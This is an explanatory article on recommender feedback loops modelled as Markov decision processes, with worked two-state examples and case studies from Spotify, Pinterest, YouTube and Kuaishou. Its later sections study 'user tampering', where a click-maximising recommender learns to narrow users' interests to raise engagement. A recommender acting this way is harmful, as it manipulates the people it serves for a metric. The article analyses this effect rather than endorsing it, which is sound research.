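# Recommender feedback loops, Markov decision processes and long-run effects on users

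## What are a recommendation feedback loop, a Markov decision process and a stationary distribution?

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as videos, songs, news stories or products, for each user of a platform whose catalogue is too large to browse. Most such systems use records of past behaviour to predict how the user will respond to each item, and rank the items by that prediction. In a feedback loop, as defined in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), people's choices supply the data that train the recommender, and its recommendations influence what they choose next. A recommender's past output therefore affects the data behind its later predictions.

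The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers developed in the 1950s. It is also the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and reward. Researchers can use an MDP to calculate how a recommendation strategy affects users over hundreds of sessions, whereas a click rate measures only the next response. They can also examine whether a recommender that gets the most clicks in the long run does so partly by changing the users themselves.

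### One user and one feed

Suppose a person opens the same feed every evening. The feed shows her a selection of items, she clicks on some of them, and the platform logs the clicks, which the recommender uses to update its estimate of her interests. What she reads also changes those interests, making her a little more interested in some topics and less in others. Either change is enough to make the next evening's selection differ from the first.

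*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) gives an equation for how a user's opinion changes. Her opinion and the position of each recommended item are numbers between −1 and 1. If she clicks, her next opinion is a weighted average of her innate opinion (weight α), her current opinion (weight β) and the item (weight 1 − α − β). If she does not click, the item drops out of the average and her opinion drifts back towards the innate one.

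Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, chosen here only to illustrate the arithmetic. A person who starts at −1, completely opposed to a proposal, clicks every time on articles at +1. Her opinion moves to 0, then 0.2, then 0.24, and settles at 0.25. She ends up mildly in favour of the proposal, but never as favourable as the articles, because her innate opinion continues to influence her. In the general formula, the innate opinion has a final weight of α/(1 − β), here 0.375, and the articles have the rest. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also prove that a user who steadily reduces her clicking until she stops returns to her innate opinion. The equation is an assumption about how opinions move, but it illustrates the subject's central questions of where repetition leads and whether it leads to the same place for everyone.

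Measuring a recommender's effect at a single point in time can be misleading. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated shoppers and music listeners, starting from the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the Last.fm listening records of 366. They retrained the recommender at regular intervals and gave each run a fixed adoption rate, the chance that a simulated user takes an item from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. Comparing the end points of runs with different adoption rates could suggest that heavier use of recommendations makes individual consumption more diverse, but within runs, individual diversity fell over time under every recommender they tried. Some of this decline may come from the simulation's rule for independent choices, which favours items the user has chosen before, rather than from the recommender.

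### From a Markov chain to a Markov decision process

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a set of states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The transition probability from one state to another is the probability of making that move in one step.

An MDP adds a decision-maker, which observes the state at each step and picks an action. The transition probabilities now depend on both the state and the action. Each step also yields a reward, a number that measures how well things went. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) applies these terms to a platform in the usual way. The recommender is the decision-maker and the users are its environment. An action is a recommended item, the reward is the user's feedback, such as a like or a dislike, and the state is a summary of the items the user has interacted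 with so far.

A very small MDP with invented numbers shows how the parts work together. The user is in one of two states, broad interests (B) or narrow interests (N). The two possible actions in each session are to show a varied feed (V) or a feed focused on one topic (F). The reward is the number of clicks in the session, after which the user may change state.

| User's state | Feed | Expected clicks in the session | Chance of changing state afterwards |
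|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Varied | 5 | 0.1 (to narrow) |
| Broad | Focused | 3 | 0.3 (to narrow) |
| Narrow | Varied | 3 | 0.3 (to broad) |
| Narrow | Focused | 8 | 0.1 (to broad) |

A focused feed bores a user with broad interests and suits a user with narrow ones. It also makes a broad user more likely to become narrow and a narrow user less likely to become broad.

In this two-state example, the Markov restriction implies that a user who turned narrow yesterday and a user who has been narrow for a year are equally likely to turn broad after the next session. If long habit makes users less likely to change, the two states are too coarse, and the modeller has to add the length of the habit to the state. *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a reinforcement-learning framework for feeds, notes that the number of possible states grows exponentially as the state includes more of the user's history.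 With a catalogue of 1,000 items, a state that records the last three items in order has a billion possible values.

### How a policy turns the decision process into a chain

A policy is the rule by which the recommender picks an action in each state. It may be deterministic ("show everyone the varied feed") or it may assign probabilities ("toss a coin for broad users"). Once the policy is settled, no decisions remain, and the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain. To get the chance of moving from state s to state s′, one averages over the actions, weighting each by the probability that the policy assigns to it:

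P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. If the recommender tosses a fair coin for broad users, their chance of turning narrow is half of 0.1 plus half of 0.3, which is 0.2. If it always shows the varied feed, the averaging is trivial and the chain has these transition probabilities:

| | To broad | To narrow |
|---|---|---|
| **From broad** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
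| **From narrow** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the user has to be in one of the states in the next session. The table is the transition matrix P of the always-varied policy. A different policy would give a different matrix and different long-run results.

The loop exists even when the policy doesn't change, because what the feed shows affects the user's state, and the policy may respond to that state in the next session. Retraining complicates this further because it replaces the policy and therefore the matrix.

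### The stationary distribution

Write d for a list of shares, one for each state, that add up to 1. Multiplying d by the transition matrix gives the shares one session later. A stationary distribution is a d that this multiplication leaves unchanged:

d = dP

*Average-DICE* (2025) gives the same condition state by state: the share in any state s′ equals the sum, over all states s, of the share in s times the chance of moving from s to s′. For the always-varied policy, the narrow share must satisfy

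d(N) = 0.1 · d(B) + 0.7 · d(N)

and hence 0.3 · d(N) = 0.1 · d(B). Because the two shares add up to 1, d(N) = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25%, and the broad share is 75%. In any two-state chain the long-run share of a state is the chance of entering it divided by the sum of the chances of entering and leaving.

We can read the 25% as the share of users who are narrow. Of 1,000 users, 250 are narrow and 750 are broad. After each session, about 75 broad users (a tenth of 750) become narrow and about 75 narrow users (three tenths of 250) become broad, so the totals stay roughly constant even though individual users keep switching groups.

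It is also the share of time that one user spends in the narrow state over the long run. A narrow spell lasts 1/0.3, or about 3.3, sessions on average, and a broad spell lasts 1/0.1, or 10. Narrow spells therefore take up about 3.3 of every 13.3 sessions, which is again a quarter.

The two readings agree because every user in the example follows the same chain. On a real platform people differ, so a survey that finds 25% of users narrow on a given day could mean that everyone is narrow a quarter of the time or that a quarter of users are always narrow. Telling these apart requires records that follow the same people over time. The difference matters to anyone concerned with individual users as well as totals.

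### How fast the shares settle, and when they do

Suppose all users start broad and the feed is always varied. Write n for the narrow share in the current session. In the next session it is

0.1 · (1 − n) + 0.7 · n = 0.1 + 0.6 · n

The stationary share, 0.25, satisfies the same rule, since 0.1 + 0.6 · 0.25 = 0.25. Subtracting this equation from the rule shows that the distance from 25% is multiplied by 0.6 (1 − 0.1 − 0.3) every session. If the narrow share starts at zero, it rises to 10%, 16%, 19.6% and 21.8%. If everyone starts narrow, it falls from 100% to 70%, 52%, 41.2% and 34.7%. The effect of the starting point fades, and both groups approach 25%.

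The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution lies within a chosen tolerance of the stationary one, whatever the starting state. For larger chains, mathematicians measure the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With two states, this is the difference between the two narrow shares. Starting in the narrow state gives the largest initial gap here, 0.75. The gap falls below 0.25, a common tolerance, after 3 sessions and below 0.01 after 9.

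A stationary distribution contains no information about this speed. If both switching chances are divided by ten, so that users turn narrow with chance 0.01 and broad with chance 0.03, the stationary share is still 25%. But the gap now shrinks by only 4% per session, so it takes 106 sessions instead of 9 to come within 0.01 of that share. For someone who opens the app daily, that is three and a half months, and many users would leave before then.

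Nor does every chain settle. For a chain with finitely many states and unchanging transition probabilities, two conditions suffice:

- From every starting state the process must end up in the same group of states, within which each state can be reached from every other.
- Movement within that group must not follow a fixed rhythm.

In two extreme cases, the two-state chain does not settle to the same long-run shares from every starting population. If neither kind of user ever changes, the factor is 1 and the long-run shares equal the initial ones. Each state is then absorbing, meaning that users who enter it never leave. If every user changes state after every session, the factor is −1, and a population that starts all broad is all narrow after one session and all broad again after two. A half-and-half split is still stationary in this case, but no other starting population reaches it.

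*A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) calls a chain that meets the first condition a unichain. It has one such group, plus possibly some states that the process eventually leaves for good. That alone is enough for a unique stationary distribution and a unique average over time. For the shares to converge session by session, the chain must also not cycle in a fixed rhythm. A chain is ergodic when its long-run shares are unique and do not depend on where it started.

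### Discounted and average reward

To compare policies over many sessions, a designer has to turn each policy's stream of rewards into a single number, and there are two standard ways to do this.

Discounted reward adds up the rewards from all sessions but gives later sessions less weight. Each session of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a click ten sessions from now counts for about 35% of a click today. With γ = 0, only the present session counts, and the recommender is myopic, meaning that it maximises only the immediate response.

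Average reward is the reward per session over an unlimited horizon. Rojas and Lee's formula multiplies the expected reward in each state by that state's long-run share, then adds the results.

average reward = Σₛ d(s) · r(s)

Here r(s) is the expected reward in state s under the policy. The always-varied feed averages 0.75 · 5 + 0.25 · 3 = 4.5 clicks per session.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the discounted sum as 1/(1 − γ) times a weighted average over states, which makes it similar in form to the long-run average. Each state's weight is the discounted fraction of time the process spends there, with early sessions counting most. Tracking the action as well as the state gives the occupancy measure, which is how often each state-action pair occurs under a policy, either discounted or in the long run. Under the always-varied policy, the long-run occupancy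 measure puts 75% on "broad, varied", 25% on "narrow, varied" and nothing on the two pairs with a focused feed.

Multiplying the discounted sum by (1 − γ) puts both measures on the same scale, clicks per session. For the always-varied policy this gives:

| Discount factor | User starts broad | User starts narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.86 | 3.43 |
| 0.9 | 4.61 | 4.17 |
| 0.99 | 4.51 | 4.46 |
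| Average reward | 4.50 | 4.50 |

As γ approaches 1, the starting state matters less and less, and both columns converge to 4.5. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) relies on this convergence, solving a discounted problem with a carefully chosen γ to come close to the best average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) likewise trains discounted algorithms and scores them by average reward. It cites a theorem that, once γ is close enough to 1, every policy that is optimal for discounted reward is also optimal for average reward.

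*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that pushing the discount factor γ towards 1 slows learning and can make it unstable. Another drawback of discounting, according to the paper, is that the solution depends on where the process starts, which is undesirable in a task that never ends.

The second complaint is less convincing for a recommender, because users start in a particular state and eventually leave. Average reward gives no weight to any finite number of early sessions. In the slow version of the example, a narrow user who quits after ten sessions of varied feed has averaged about 3.2 clicks per session, well below the long-run figure of 4.5. Average reward suits a platform whose users stay much longer than the mixing time. When users leave sooner, discounted reward summarizes their experience more accurately, provided the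 discount factor matches how long they stay.

The point at which rewards stop being counted can matter even more than the discount factor. *RecoMind* treats each session as a separate episode, which ends when the user leaves the platform. In the two-state example, users change state between sessions, so a reward that stops at the end of the session doesn't reflect whether the feed left the user in the broad or narrow state, unless the designer adds a proxy for later visits.

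## How are real recommenders built as Markov decision processes?

The two-state example specified its states, actions and rewards. A platform has to choose its own, and it can use only what it records. It records what people clicked, played or saved, but not whether their interests are broad or narrow. The recommender's policy can respond to a change in the user only if that change affects the chosen state or reward.

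### From mail-order catalogues to YouTube

Businesses applied MDPs to repeat customers from early on. Ronald Howard later recalled that work on catalogue mailings at Sears, Roebuck had inspired him to invent policy iteration in 1960. Policy iteration estimates each action's long-run value, assuming the current policy is followed afterwards, then switches to the action with the highest estimated value in each state, and repeats. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) recount this history in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, their paper on Spotify's podcast recommender, and cite Shani, Heckerman and Brafman's 2005 paper as an early proposal to treat recommendation as a reinforcement-learning problem.

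Interest revived in the late 2010s, when deep neural networks made much larger problems manageable. In 2019 YouTube engineers described a recommender built on REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that adjusts the policy's probabilities directly in small steps, raising those of actions that were followed by high rewards. Training on logs from an older policy needs a correction, because that policy led users into different states. Another YouTube system from 2019 chose whole lists of videos to maximise viewing time until the end of the session. In 2022 YouTube engineers described an actor-critic system, which adds a second model that estimates long-run value and uses those estimates to steer the policy.

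### The state

Most designers build the state from recent interactions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) give a typical example in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, where the state is a grid of click counts with one row per content category and one column per time window, such as the last hour or day.

In Pinterest's *RecoMind*, the state consists of an embedding of the user (a list of numbers summarising her interests), the last few recommended items and her response to each. After each recommendation, the newest item replaces the oldest, but the embedding stays fixed throughout a simulated session. A policy trained this way can therefore learn how recent items affect the response to the next one, but not how months of recommendations affect a person's interests.

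Spotify's state includes a taste embedding and the immediate context, such as the time of day. It also contains a record of the user's history with each podcast, which Maystre and colleagues call the content-relationship state. They update it daily as a moving average:

new value = α · old value + (1 − α) · (1 if the user listened today, otherwise 0)

With α = 0.9, one day of listening to a new podcast moves the value from 0 to 0.1. With α = 0.5, the value moves to 0.5 but fades faster afterwards. Keeping several averages with different values of α lets the state distinguish a new habit from an old one that has lapsed.

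This summary leaves out how the user found the podcast. Using it means assuming that two people with the same tastes and listening records will return to a show equally often, even if one found it through a banner and the other searched for it. When Spotify checked this assumption, the model, which had been trained on discoveries from all over the app, made predictions that closely matched the later behaviour of people who found shows through the banner.

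### The action

The simplest action is to recommend one item, but many feeds show several at once, which greatly increases the number of possible actions. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, defines an action as a list of six items. With only 1,000 candidates and repeats allowed, there are 10¹⁸ such lists. For its list recommender, YouTube avoided this problem by assuming that the value of a list is a sum of values for its items.

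Spotify changes the recommendation at one position in the app and leaves the rest to the existing recommender. The calculation assumes that recommending one show does not affect listening to other shows. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably false, since a successful recommendation may displace other listening and a poor one may annoy the user into closing the app.

### The reward

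Clicks and watch time are easy to use as rewards because they arrive quickly and in large numbers. *RecoMind* instead uses the probability that the user will save a video, as predicted by Pinterest's existing ranking model. The same model simulates the user during training. In a small-scale comparison, rewards of 0 or 1 for predicted events produced no improvement after 500,000 training samples, whereas the probabilities produced steady gains. However, any error in the model's predictions becomes part of the objective.

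Return visits are closer to what platforms want, but they are much harder to use. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, explain that nobody can tell which of a session's many recommendations brought the user back. If the system gives a reward only when a session starts or ends, most steps carry no information. They propose training a reward model on comparisons between pairs of user histories. A person, or a program with fixed criteria, picks the better history, and the model assigns a reward to every step so that

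P(history 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁))

where R₀ and R₁ are the total predicted rewards of the two histories. If history 1 has a total one point higher, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers it is 73%. Xue and colleagues describe the result as learning from human preferences, but the preferences belong to the labeller. In their example the labeller prefers the history in which the user becomes more active, on the assumption that activity indicates satisfaction.

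Pinterest has also looked for early signs that infrequent users will start visiting more often. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving items and exploring related ones predicted this change. Light browsing across many topics was negatively associated with it after the researchers adjusted for how much content each person had seen, although the unadjusted association was positive.

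They also modelled sessions as a Markov chain, with leaving the site as the absorbing state. A user who had just opened and saved an item on the home feed went on to view an average of 7.80 further pages of content, compared with 4.45 for someone who had only arrived there. People who save things may have planned a longer visit anyway, so the gap doesn't show how much a recommender could lengthen a session by prompting a save.

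### The horizon

The total weight of all present and future steps, 1/(1 − γ), is a rough measure of how far ahead a discounted objective reaches. *RecoMind* sets γ at 0.75 per recommendation, giving an effective horizon of four items. A save ten items later has 6% of the weight of a save now. Maystre and colleagues cite earlier news and shopping systems with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, or horizons of about two and ten recommendations.

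Spotify uses days as its time steps. Its theoretical model gives users a constant chance of leaving each day, whatever the app recommends, which has the same effect as a discount factor. A discount factor of 59/60 would give a horizon of 60 days. But real users don't leave at a constant rate, so Spotify's researchers dropped the discount and counted the days a user listened during a 60-day window. They chose 60 days because it was long enough for a listening habit to appear and short enough to test.

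The Kuaishou paper formally uses an unlimited horizon, but it treats a user's interactions as one continuous stream and ignores when the user leaves and comes back. A policy trained on that objective gets no direct reward for bringing someone back sooner.

### What the live tests found

Spotify's method turns its long-term objective into a simple score for shows that the user has never tried:

score = chance of listening if recommended × (1 + expected later days of listening)

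Suppose one show has a 10% chance of a first listen, which leads to two more days of listening, while another has a 6% chance and leads to nine more days. Counting the first day, the shows score 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.06 × 10 = 0.6. A myopic recommender would choose the first show, but Spotify's would choose the second. For a familiar show, the full formula subtracts the listening that would probably have happened without the recommendation.

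The score estimates the value of changing one recommendation while the old policy makes all the later ones. Using it is therefore one round of policy iteration on one part of the app, which may not find the best long-run policy. According to Maystre and colleagues, illustrative offline experiments suggest that this specialised structure needs up to 120,000 times less data than more generic methods.

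Spotify and Pinterest evaluated their systems with A/B tests, in which a platform randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results.

| System | What it optimises | Horizon | Change against the short-term recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, home banner | Days of listening to the recommended show | 60 days, no discount | +81% minutes with that show over 60 days, among affected users |
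| Spotify, podcast shelf | The same | The same | +1.7% podcast minutes in week 8 |
| RecoMind | Predicted saves | One session, γ = 0.75 | +15.81% videos watched for at least 10 seconds; +4.71% sessions with at least 10 interactions |
| Pinterest home feed, deeper-session rewards | Immediate responses plus predicted later actions | Rest of the session | +0.36% successful sessions; +0.1% weekly active users |

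The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Spotify's 81% is for a single recommendation drawn from short lists of the company's own and exclusive shows. It leaves out the 37% of users for whom every tested policy picked the same show. Fewer people tried the recommended show than in the control group, but the average number of days on which people listened to it rose by 32%.

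The shelf experiment is better evidence about overall behaviour, because it ran for nine weeks and counted all podcast listening. An increase in that total can't come entirely from one podcast displacing another, although it could come at the expense of music. The benefit took weeks to develop, so a short test would have underestimated it.

RecoMind's test covered 40 million users and compared it with a policy that ranked videos by predicted saves alone, so the gains don't show how it would perform against a ranker that combines several predictions. The simulator forecast the direction of the effects correctly but was unreliable about their size. Saves rose by 3.69%, less than the forecast 4.8%, while the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds rose by more than the forecast 9.1%.

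The other Pinterest project adds predictions of later behaviour to an ordinary ranking model and tunes their weights, rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning. One addition penalises items that people open and abandon almost immediately. With a one-second cutoff for everyone, the home feed's overall figures improved, but activity and retention declined among less frequent users. Wang and colleagues then shortened the cutoff to half a second for those users, and in the next month-long test the trends were positive for both frequent and less frequent users.

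### The state and the person

In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) model a user's internal state separately from her observed behaviour. One equation describes how recommendations change the internal state, and another describes how that state produces clicks or watch time. They argue that recommenders based on reinforcement learning often use a simplified version of the first equation to keep the problem tractable, and so leave out some of the ways recommendations change people.

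Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the gap with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. Both received the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appeared in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so the recommender has to treat them identically, even though Alice is more likely than Bob to click if the next article is about federal politics.

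A state that includes the platform's entire record of a user is automatically Markov as a description of what the platform knows, since there is nothing earlier to add. It still can't separate Alice from Bob today, though a longer record might eventually do so. A shorter summary has the further problem that what it leaves out may help predict what happens next.

The two-state example can show this. Suppose that the platform can't observe whether a user is broad or narrow, and records only whether each session was busy or quiet. On a varied feed, 80% of a broad user's sessions are busy, compared with 20% of a narrow user's (again, invented numbers). The feed has always been varied, so 75% of users are broad at the outset. After one busy session, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the user was broad to 0.6/0.65, or 92%. Allowing for a possible change of state afterwards brings it down to 85%.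 Repeating the calculation for two sessions gives:

| Last two sessions | Chance that the user is now broad | Chance that the next session is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, then busy | 88% | 73% |
| Quiet, then busy | 80% | 68% |
| Busy, then quiet | 66% | 59% |
| Quiet, then quiet | 44% | 47% |

The latest session was busy in both of the first two rows, but the forecasts differ. So a state that contains only the latest session is not Markov, even though the user's real state is.

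Mathematicians call this a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker receives clues about the state instead of the state itself. If the probabilities are known, it can use its belief, here the chance that the user is broad, as a new state that does satisfy the Markov condition. Real platforms must also learn the probabilities, and people have many more than two possible states. The Kuaishou paper describes its user environment as partially observable, and Spotify's theoretical model includes a hidden type for each user, though both systems make decisions from encoded histories.

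A recommender's uncertainty about a user's state can also change that state. A user who had a busy session and then a quiet one is broad with probability 66%. A focused feed would still get more expected clicks from her than a varied one, 4.7 against 4.3, because narrow users click so much on focused feeds. A myopic recommender therefore shows her the focused feed. If she is in fact broad, this raises her chance of becoming narrow after the session from 0.1 to 0.3.

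In Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagram, users' hidden interests affect their next clicks, and recommendations affect their later interests. The second link makes user tampering possible, in which a recommender learns to change people's opinions because doing so raises later engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation to test for it.

### How much of this is in use?

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, calls reinforcement learning in recommendation "largely experimental" and not yet widely deployed. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) wrote that major platforms such as Facebook had already begun to integrate it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists recommendation among the method's real-world deployments.

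Much of the disagreement is about which systems count. De Pasquale and colleagues mean systems that treat the whole recommender as a policy and train it by policy gradients. YouTube's REINFORCE and actor-critic recommenders fit that description and are the clearest exceptions to the claim, although a few systems at one company are not wide deployment.

Spotify's method is in production in several parts of the app and supports recommendations for hundreds of millions of people. It estimates long-run values with ordinary prediction models and makes one policy improvement. Pinterest uses its downstream rewards on its home feed, related items, search and notifications, but Wang and colleagues present them as a way to avoid the difficulties of policy-gradient training. RecoMind is full reinforcement learning, and the evidence for it comes from a large live experiment rather than a permanent launch.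 The RecoMind paper describes deployment on this scale as scarce.

Large platforms already use long-term objectives, but there is little published evidence for recommenders that learn a complete policy over months of a user's life. Companies don't have to disclose what they run, and failed trials are less likely to be published, so we can't tell from the literature how common either approach is.

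## What does the stationary distribution show that click rates do not?

In the two-state example, a recommender chooses which feed to show broad users and which to show narrow ones, so there are four deterministic policies. Suppose the platform has shown everyone the varied feed until now, so that a quarter of its users are narrow, and then adopts one of the four.

| Policy | Feed for broad users | Feed for narrow users | Clicks in the first session | Long-run narrow share | Long-run clicks per session |
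|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always varied | Varied | Varied | 4.50 | 25% | 4.50 |
| Myopic | Varied | Focused | 5.75 | 50% | 6.50 |
| Always focused | Focused | Focused | 4.25 | 75% | 6.75 |
| Reverse of myopic | Focused | Varied | 3.00 | 50% | 3.00 |

The always-focused policy gets fewer clicks than doing nothing in the first session, but the most clicks of all the policies in the long run. In the first session, three quarters of users are still broad, and they click 3 times on a focused feed instead of 5. But the focused feed also turns broad users narrow three times as fast, and narrow users click 8 times a session on it, so clicks rise as more users become narrow.

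The myopic policy also increases the share of narrow users, although that isn't its objective. Broad users see the same feed as before and turn narrow at the same rate. Narrow users now see the focused feed, so they stay narrow for an average of 10 sessions instead of 3.3, and their share doubles. A platform's users can therefore become narrower even if nobody designed the recommender to narrow them and it didn't learn to.

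Going from the myopic policy to the always-focused one raises clicks by only 4%, but it raises the narrow share from 50% to 75%. Two policies can look almost the same on a dashboard of clicks and leave very different populations behind them. (A designer who wanted to cap the narrow share at 50% would lose a quarter of a click per session.)

Which policy gets more clicks in the long run depends on how much narrow users click. If they clicked 7 times on a focused feed instead of 8, both policies would average 6 clicks per session. If they clicked 6 times, the myopic policy would average 5.5 and the other policy 5.25, so a recommender that maximized long-run average clicks would not narrow broad users.

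### How patient must the recommender be?

Showing a broad user the focused feed costs 2 clicks now. It also raises her chance of being narrow in the next session by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3. Write D for the number of discounted clicks, from the current session onwards, by which a narrow user exceeds a broad one. The sacrifice pays when

0.2 · γ · D > 2

To find D, suppose the recommender otherwise follows the myopic policy. A narrow user then clicks 3 times more than a broad one in the current session (8 against 5). In the next session she is still narrow with chance 0.9, whereas the broad user has become narrow with chance 0.1, so 0.8 of the difference between them survives. Hence

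D = 3 + 0.8 · γ · D, which gives D = 3/(1 − 0.8γ)

Putting this into the condition gives 3γ > 10 − 8γ, or γ > 10/11, about 0.91. Starting from the always-focused policy gives the same threshold. The threshold does not apply to narrow users, because the focused feed gets more clicks from them immediately and also keeps them narrow.

A discount factor of 10/11 corresponds to a horizon of 11 sessions. A recommender with a shorter horizon still looks ahead, but in this example it makes the same choices as a myopic one.

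In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) define the Blackwell discount factor as the value of γ above which discounted optimality guarantees average-reward optimality. They prove that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has one below 1, whether or not its chains are ergodic. Their proof uses the fact that the difference in value between two policies is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Unless the policies are always equal in value, this difference is zero at only finitely many values of γ, and their ranking cannot change above the largest of them. For the always-focused and myopic policies, the only such value between 0 and 1 is 10/11.

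Comparing this threshold with real systems requires using the same unit of time. The shopping recommender that Maystre and colleagues cite applies its discount factor of 0.9 to each recommendation, so if a session contains 20 of them, the factor from one session to the next is about 0.12. Rewards from next week therefore barely affect what such a system recommends, although its recommendations may still change the user as the myopic policy's do.

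### A change of policy has two effects

A new policy changes both factors in the average-reward formula, Σₛ d(s) · r(s), where d(s) is the share of users in a given state and r(s) is the clicks they produce. Switching from always varied to myopic immediately raises average clicks by 1.25 per session among the same users, and the later rise in the narrow share adds another 0.75. Switching from myopic to always focused lowers clicks by 1 at first, and the change in the population then adds 1.25.

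A click rate measured on today's users includes only the immediate effect. Suppose a platform that uses the myopic policy tries the always-focused one on a random sample of users. In the first session they click 5.5 times, 15% less than the control group's 6.5. Their narrow share then climbs from 50% to 60%, 66% and 69.6%. They overtake the control group in the fifth session, but their total clicks since the start catch up only in the thirteenth. If the platform compared totals after twelve sessions, it would reject the policy that gets more clicks in the long run.

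Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, give an exact formula for the long-run difference between an old policy π and a new policy π′:

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) = Σₛ d′(s) · Σₐ π′(a | s) · A(s, a)

Here ρ is the average reward and d′ is the stationary distribution of the new policy. The advantage A(s, a) is the total number of clicks gained by taking action a once in state s and then returning to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The formula is an average-reward version of the performance-difference lemma that Kakade and Langford published in 2002.

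Here the old policy is the myopic one. Showing a broad user one focused feed loses 2 clicks now. With no discounting, a narrow user is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 more clicks than a broad one, so the extra 0.2 chance of becoming narrow is worth 3 clicks. The advantage of the focused feed is therefore 3 − 2 = +1 click. Under the new policy 25% of users are broad, so the long-run gain is 0.25 · 1 = 0.25 clicks per session, as in the table.

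The formula uses the population that the new policy will eventually produce, but before launch the platform has only the old one. Under the myopic policy, 50% of users are broad. An analyst who used that share would forecast a gain of 0.5 even with the correct advantage, when the true gain is 0.25. According to Zhang and Ross, the error from using the old shares is at most twice the product of the largest average advantage in any state and the total variation distance between the two stationary distributions. In the example the bound is 2 · 1 · 0.25 = 0.5, and the actual error is 0.25.

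A small change in policy can also move the stationary distribution a long way if the chain mixes slowly. Suppose the platform shows broad users the focused feed in 5% of their sessions and otherwise keeps the myopic policy. Their chance of turning narrow rises from 0.10 to 0.11, and the long-run narrow share rises from 50% to 52.4%. Now suppose interests are more settled, so that under the myopic policy users switch in either direction with chance 0.01, while a focused feed still adds 0.2 to a broad user's chance of turning narrow. Showing the focused feed in the same 5% of sessions doubles that chance to 0.02 and eventually raises the narrow share to 66.7%. After one session the share is only 50.5%, so a short test would barely detect a change that eventually adds a sixth of all users to the narrow group.

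### How learning algorithms account for the effect

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE need to know how average reward responds to a small change in the policy's parameter θ. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that

∂ρ/∂θ = Σₛ d(s) · Σₐ ∂π(a | s)/∂θ · Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The formula has no term for the change in d(s). This is convenient, because the algorithm can estimate the gradient from states visited under the current policy. It is also easy to misread as meaning that the policy's influence on the population doesn't count. That influence is inside Q, which includes the rewards from all the states to which an action leads.

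In the example, let θ be the probability of showing a broad user the focused feed. Differentiating the average reward directly at θ = 0 gives two terms. Half the users are broad and each loses 2 clicks, which contributes −1. The narrow share grows at a rate of 0.5 and each additional narrow user brings 3 more clicks, which contributes +1.5. The total is +0.5. The theorem gives the same answer in one step: it multiplies the broad share, 0.5, by the focused feed's long-run advantage over the varied feed, 1 click.

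If a designer replaces Q with the clicks in the current session, the second contribution disappears and the gradient becomes −1. The learner then shows focused feeds to broad users less often. So whether an algorithm has an incentive to change its users depends on how far into the future its estimate of Q extends. Experiments with simulated users have tested whether learners act on that incentive.

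An algorithm can also weight states incorrectly when the objective is discounted. The exact gradient for a user who starts in a given state weights the state at step t by γᵗ. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) shows that without this factor, the update reflects how a policy change affects the value of states but not their distribution.

### Learning one session at a time

Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, explain what a recommender misses when, like RecoMind, it treats each session as a separate episode. The group, from McGill University, Microsoft Research, Facebook and DeepMind, splits the reward that a platform earns in a month into three factors:

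reward per month = reward per recommendation × recommendations per session × sessions per month

A recommender trained on immediate responses increases the first factor and may reduce the other two. Training on whole sessions accounts for the first two factors but still treats the number and kind of sessions as fixed.

Their example is an online shop that can make two recommendations per session and that a customer could visit up to five times a month. The shop collected its data while recommending items at random, so customers had seen the whole range and came back for all sorts of purchases. A session-level learner trained on these data recommends whatever completes the current purchase, and it makes a sale in every session. But it never shows customers what else the shop sells, so two of the five sessions never take place. Its conversion rate is still 100% because the metric counts only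 sessions that occurred.

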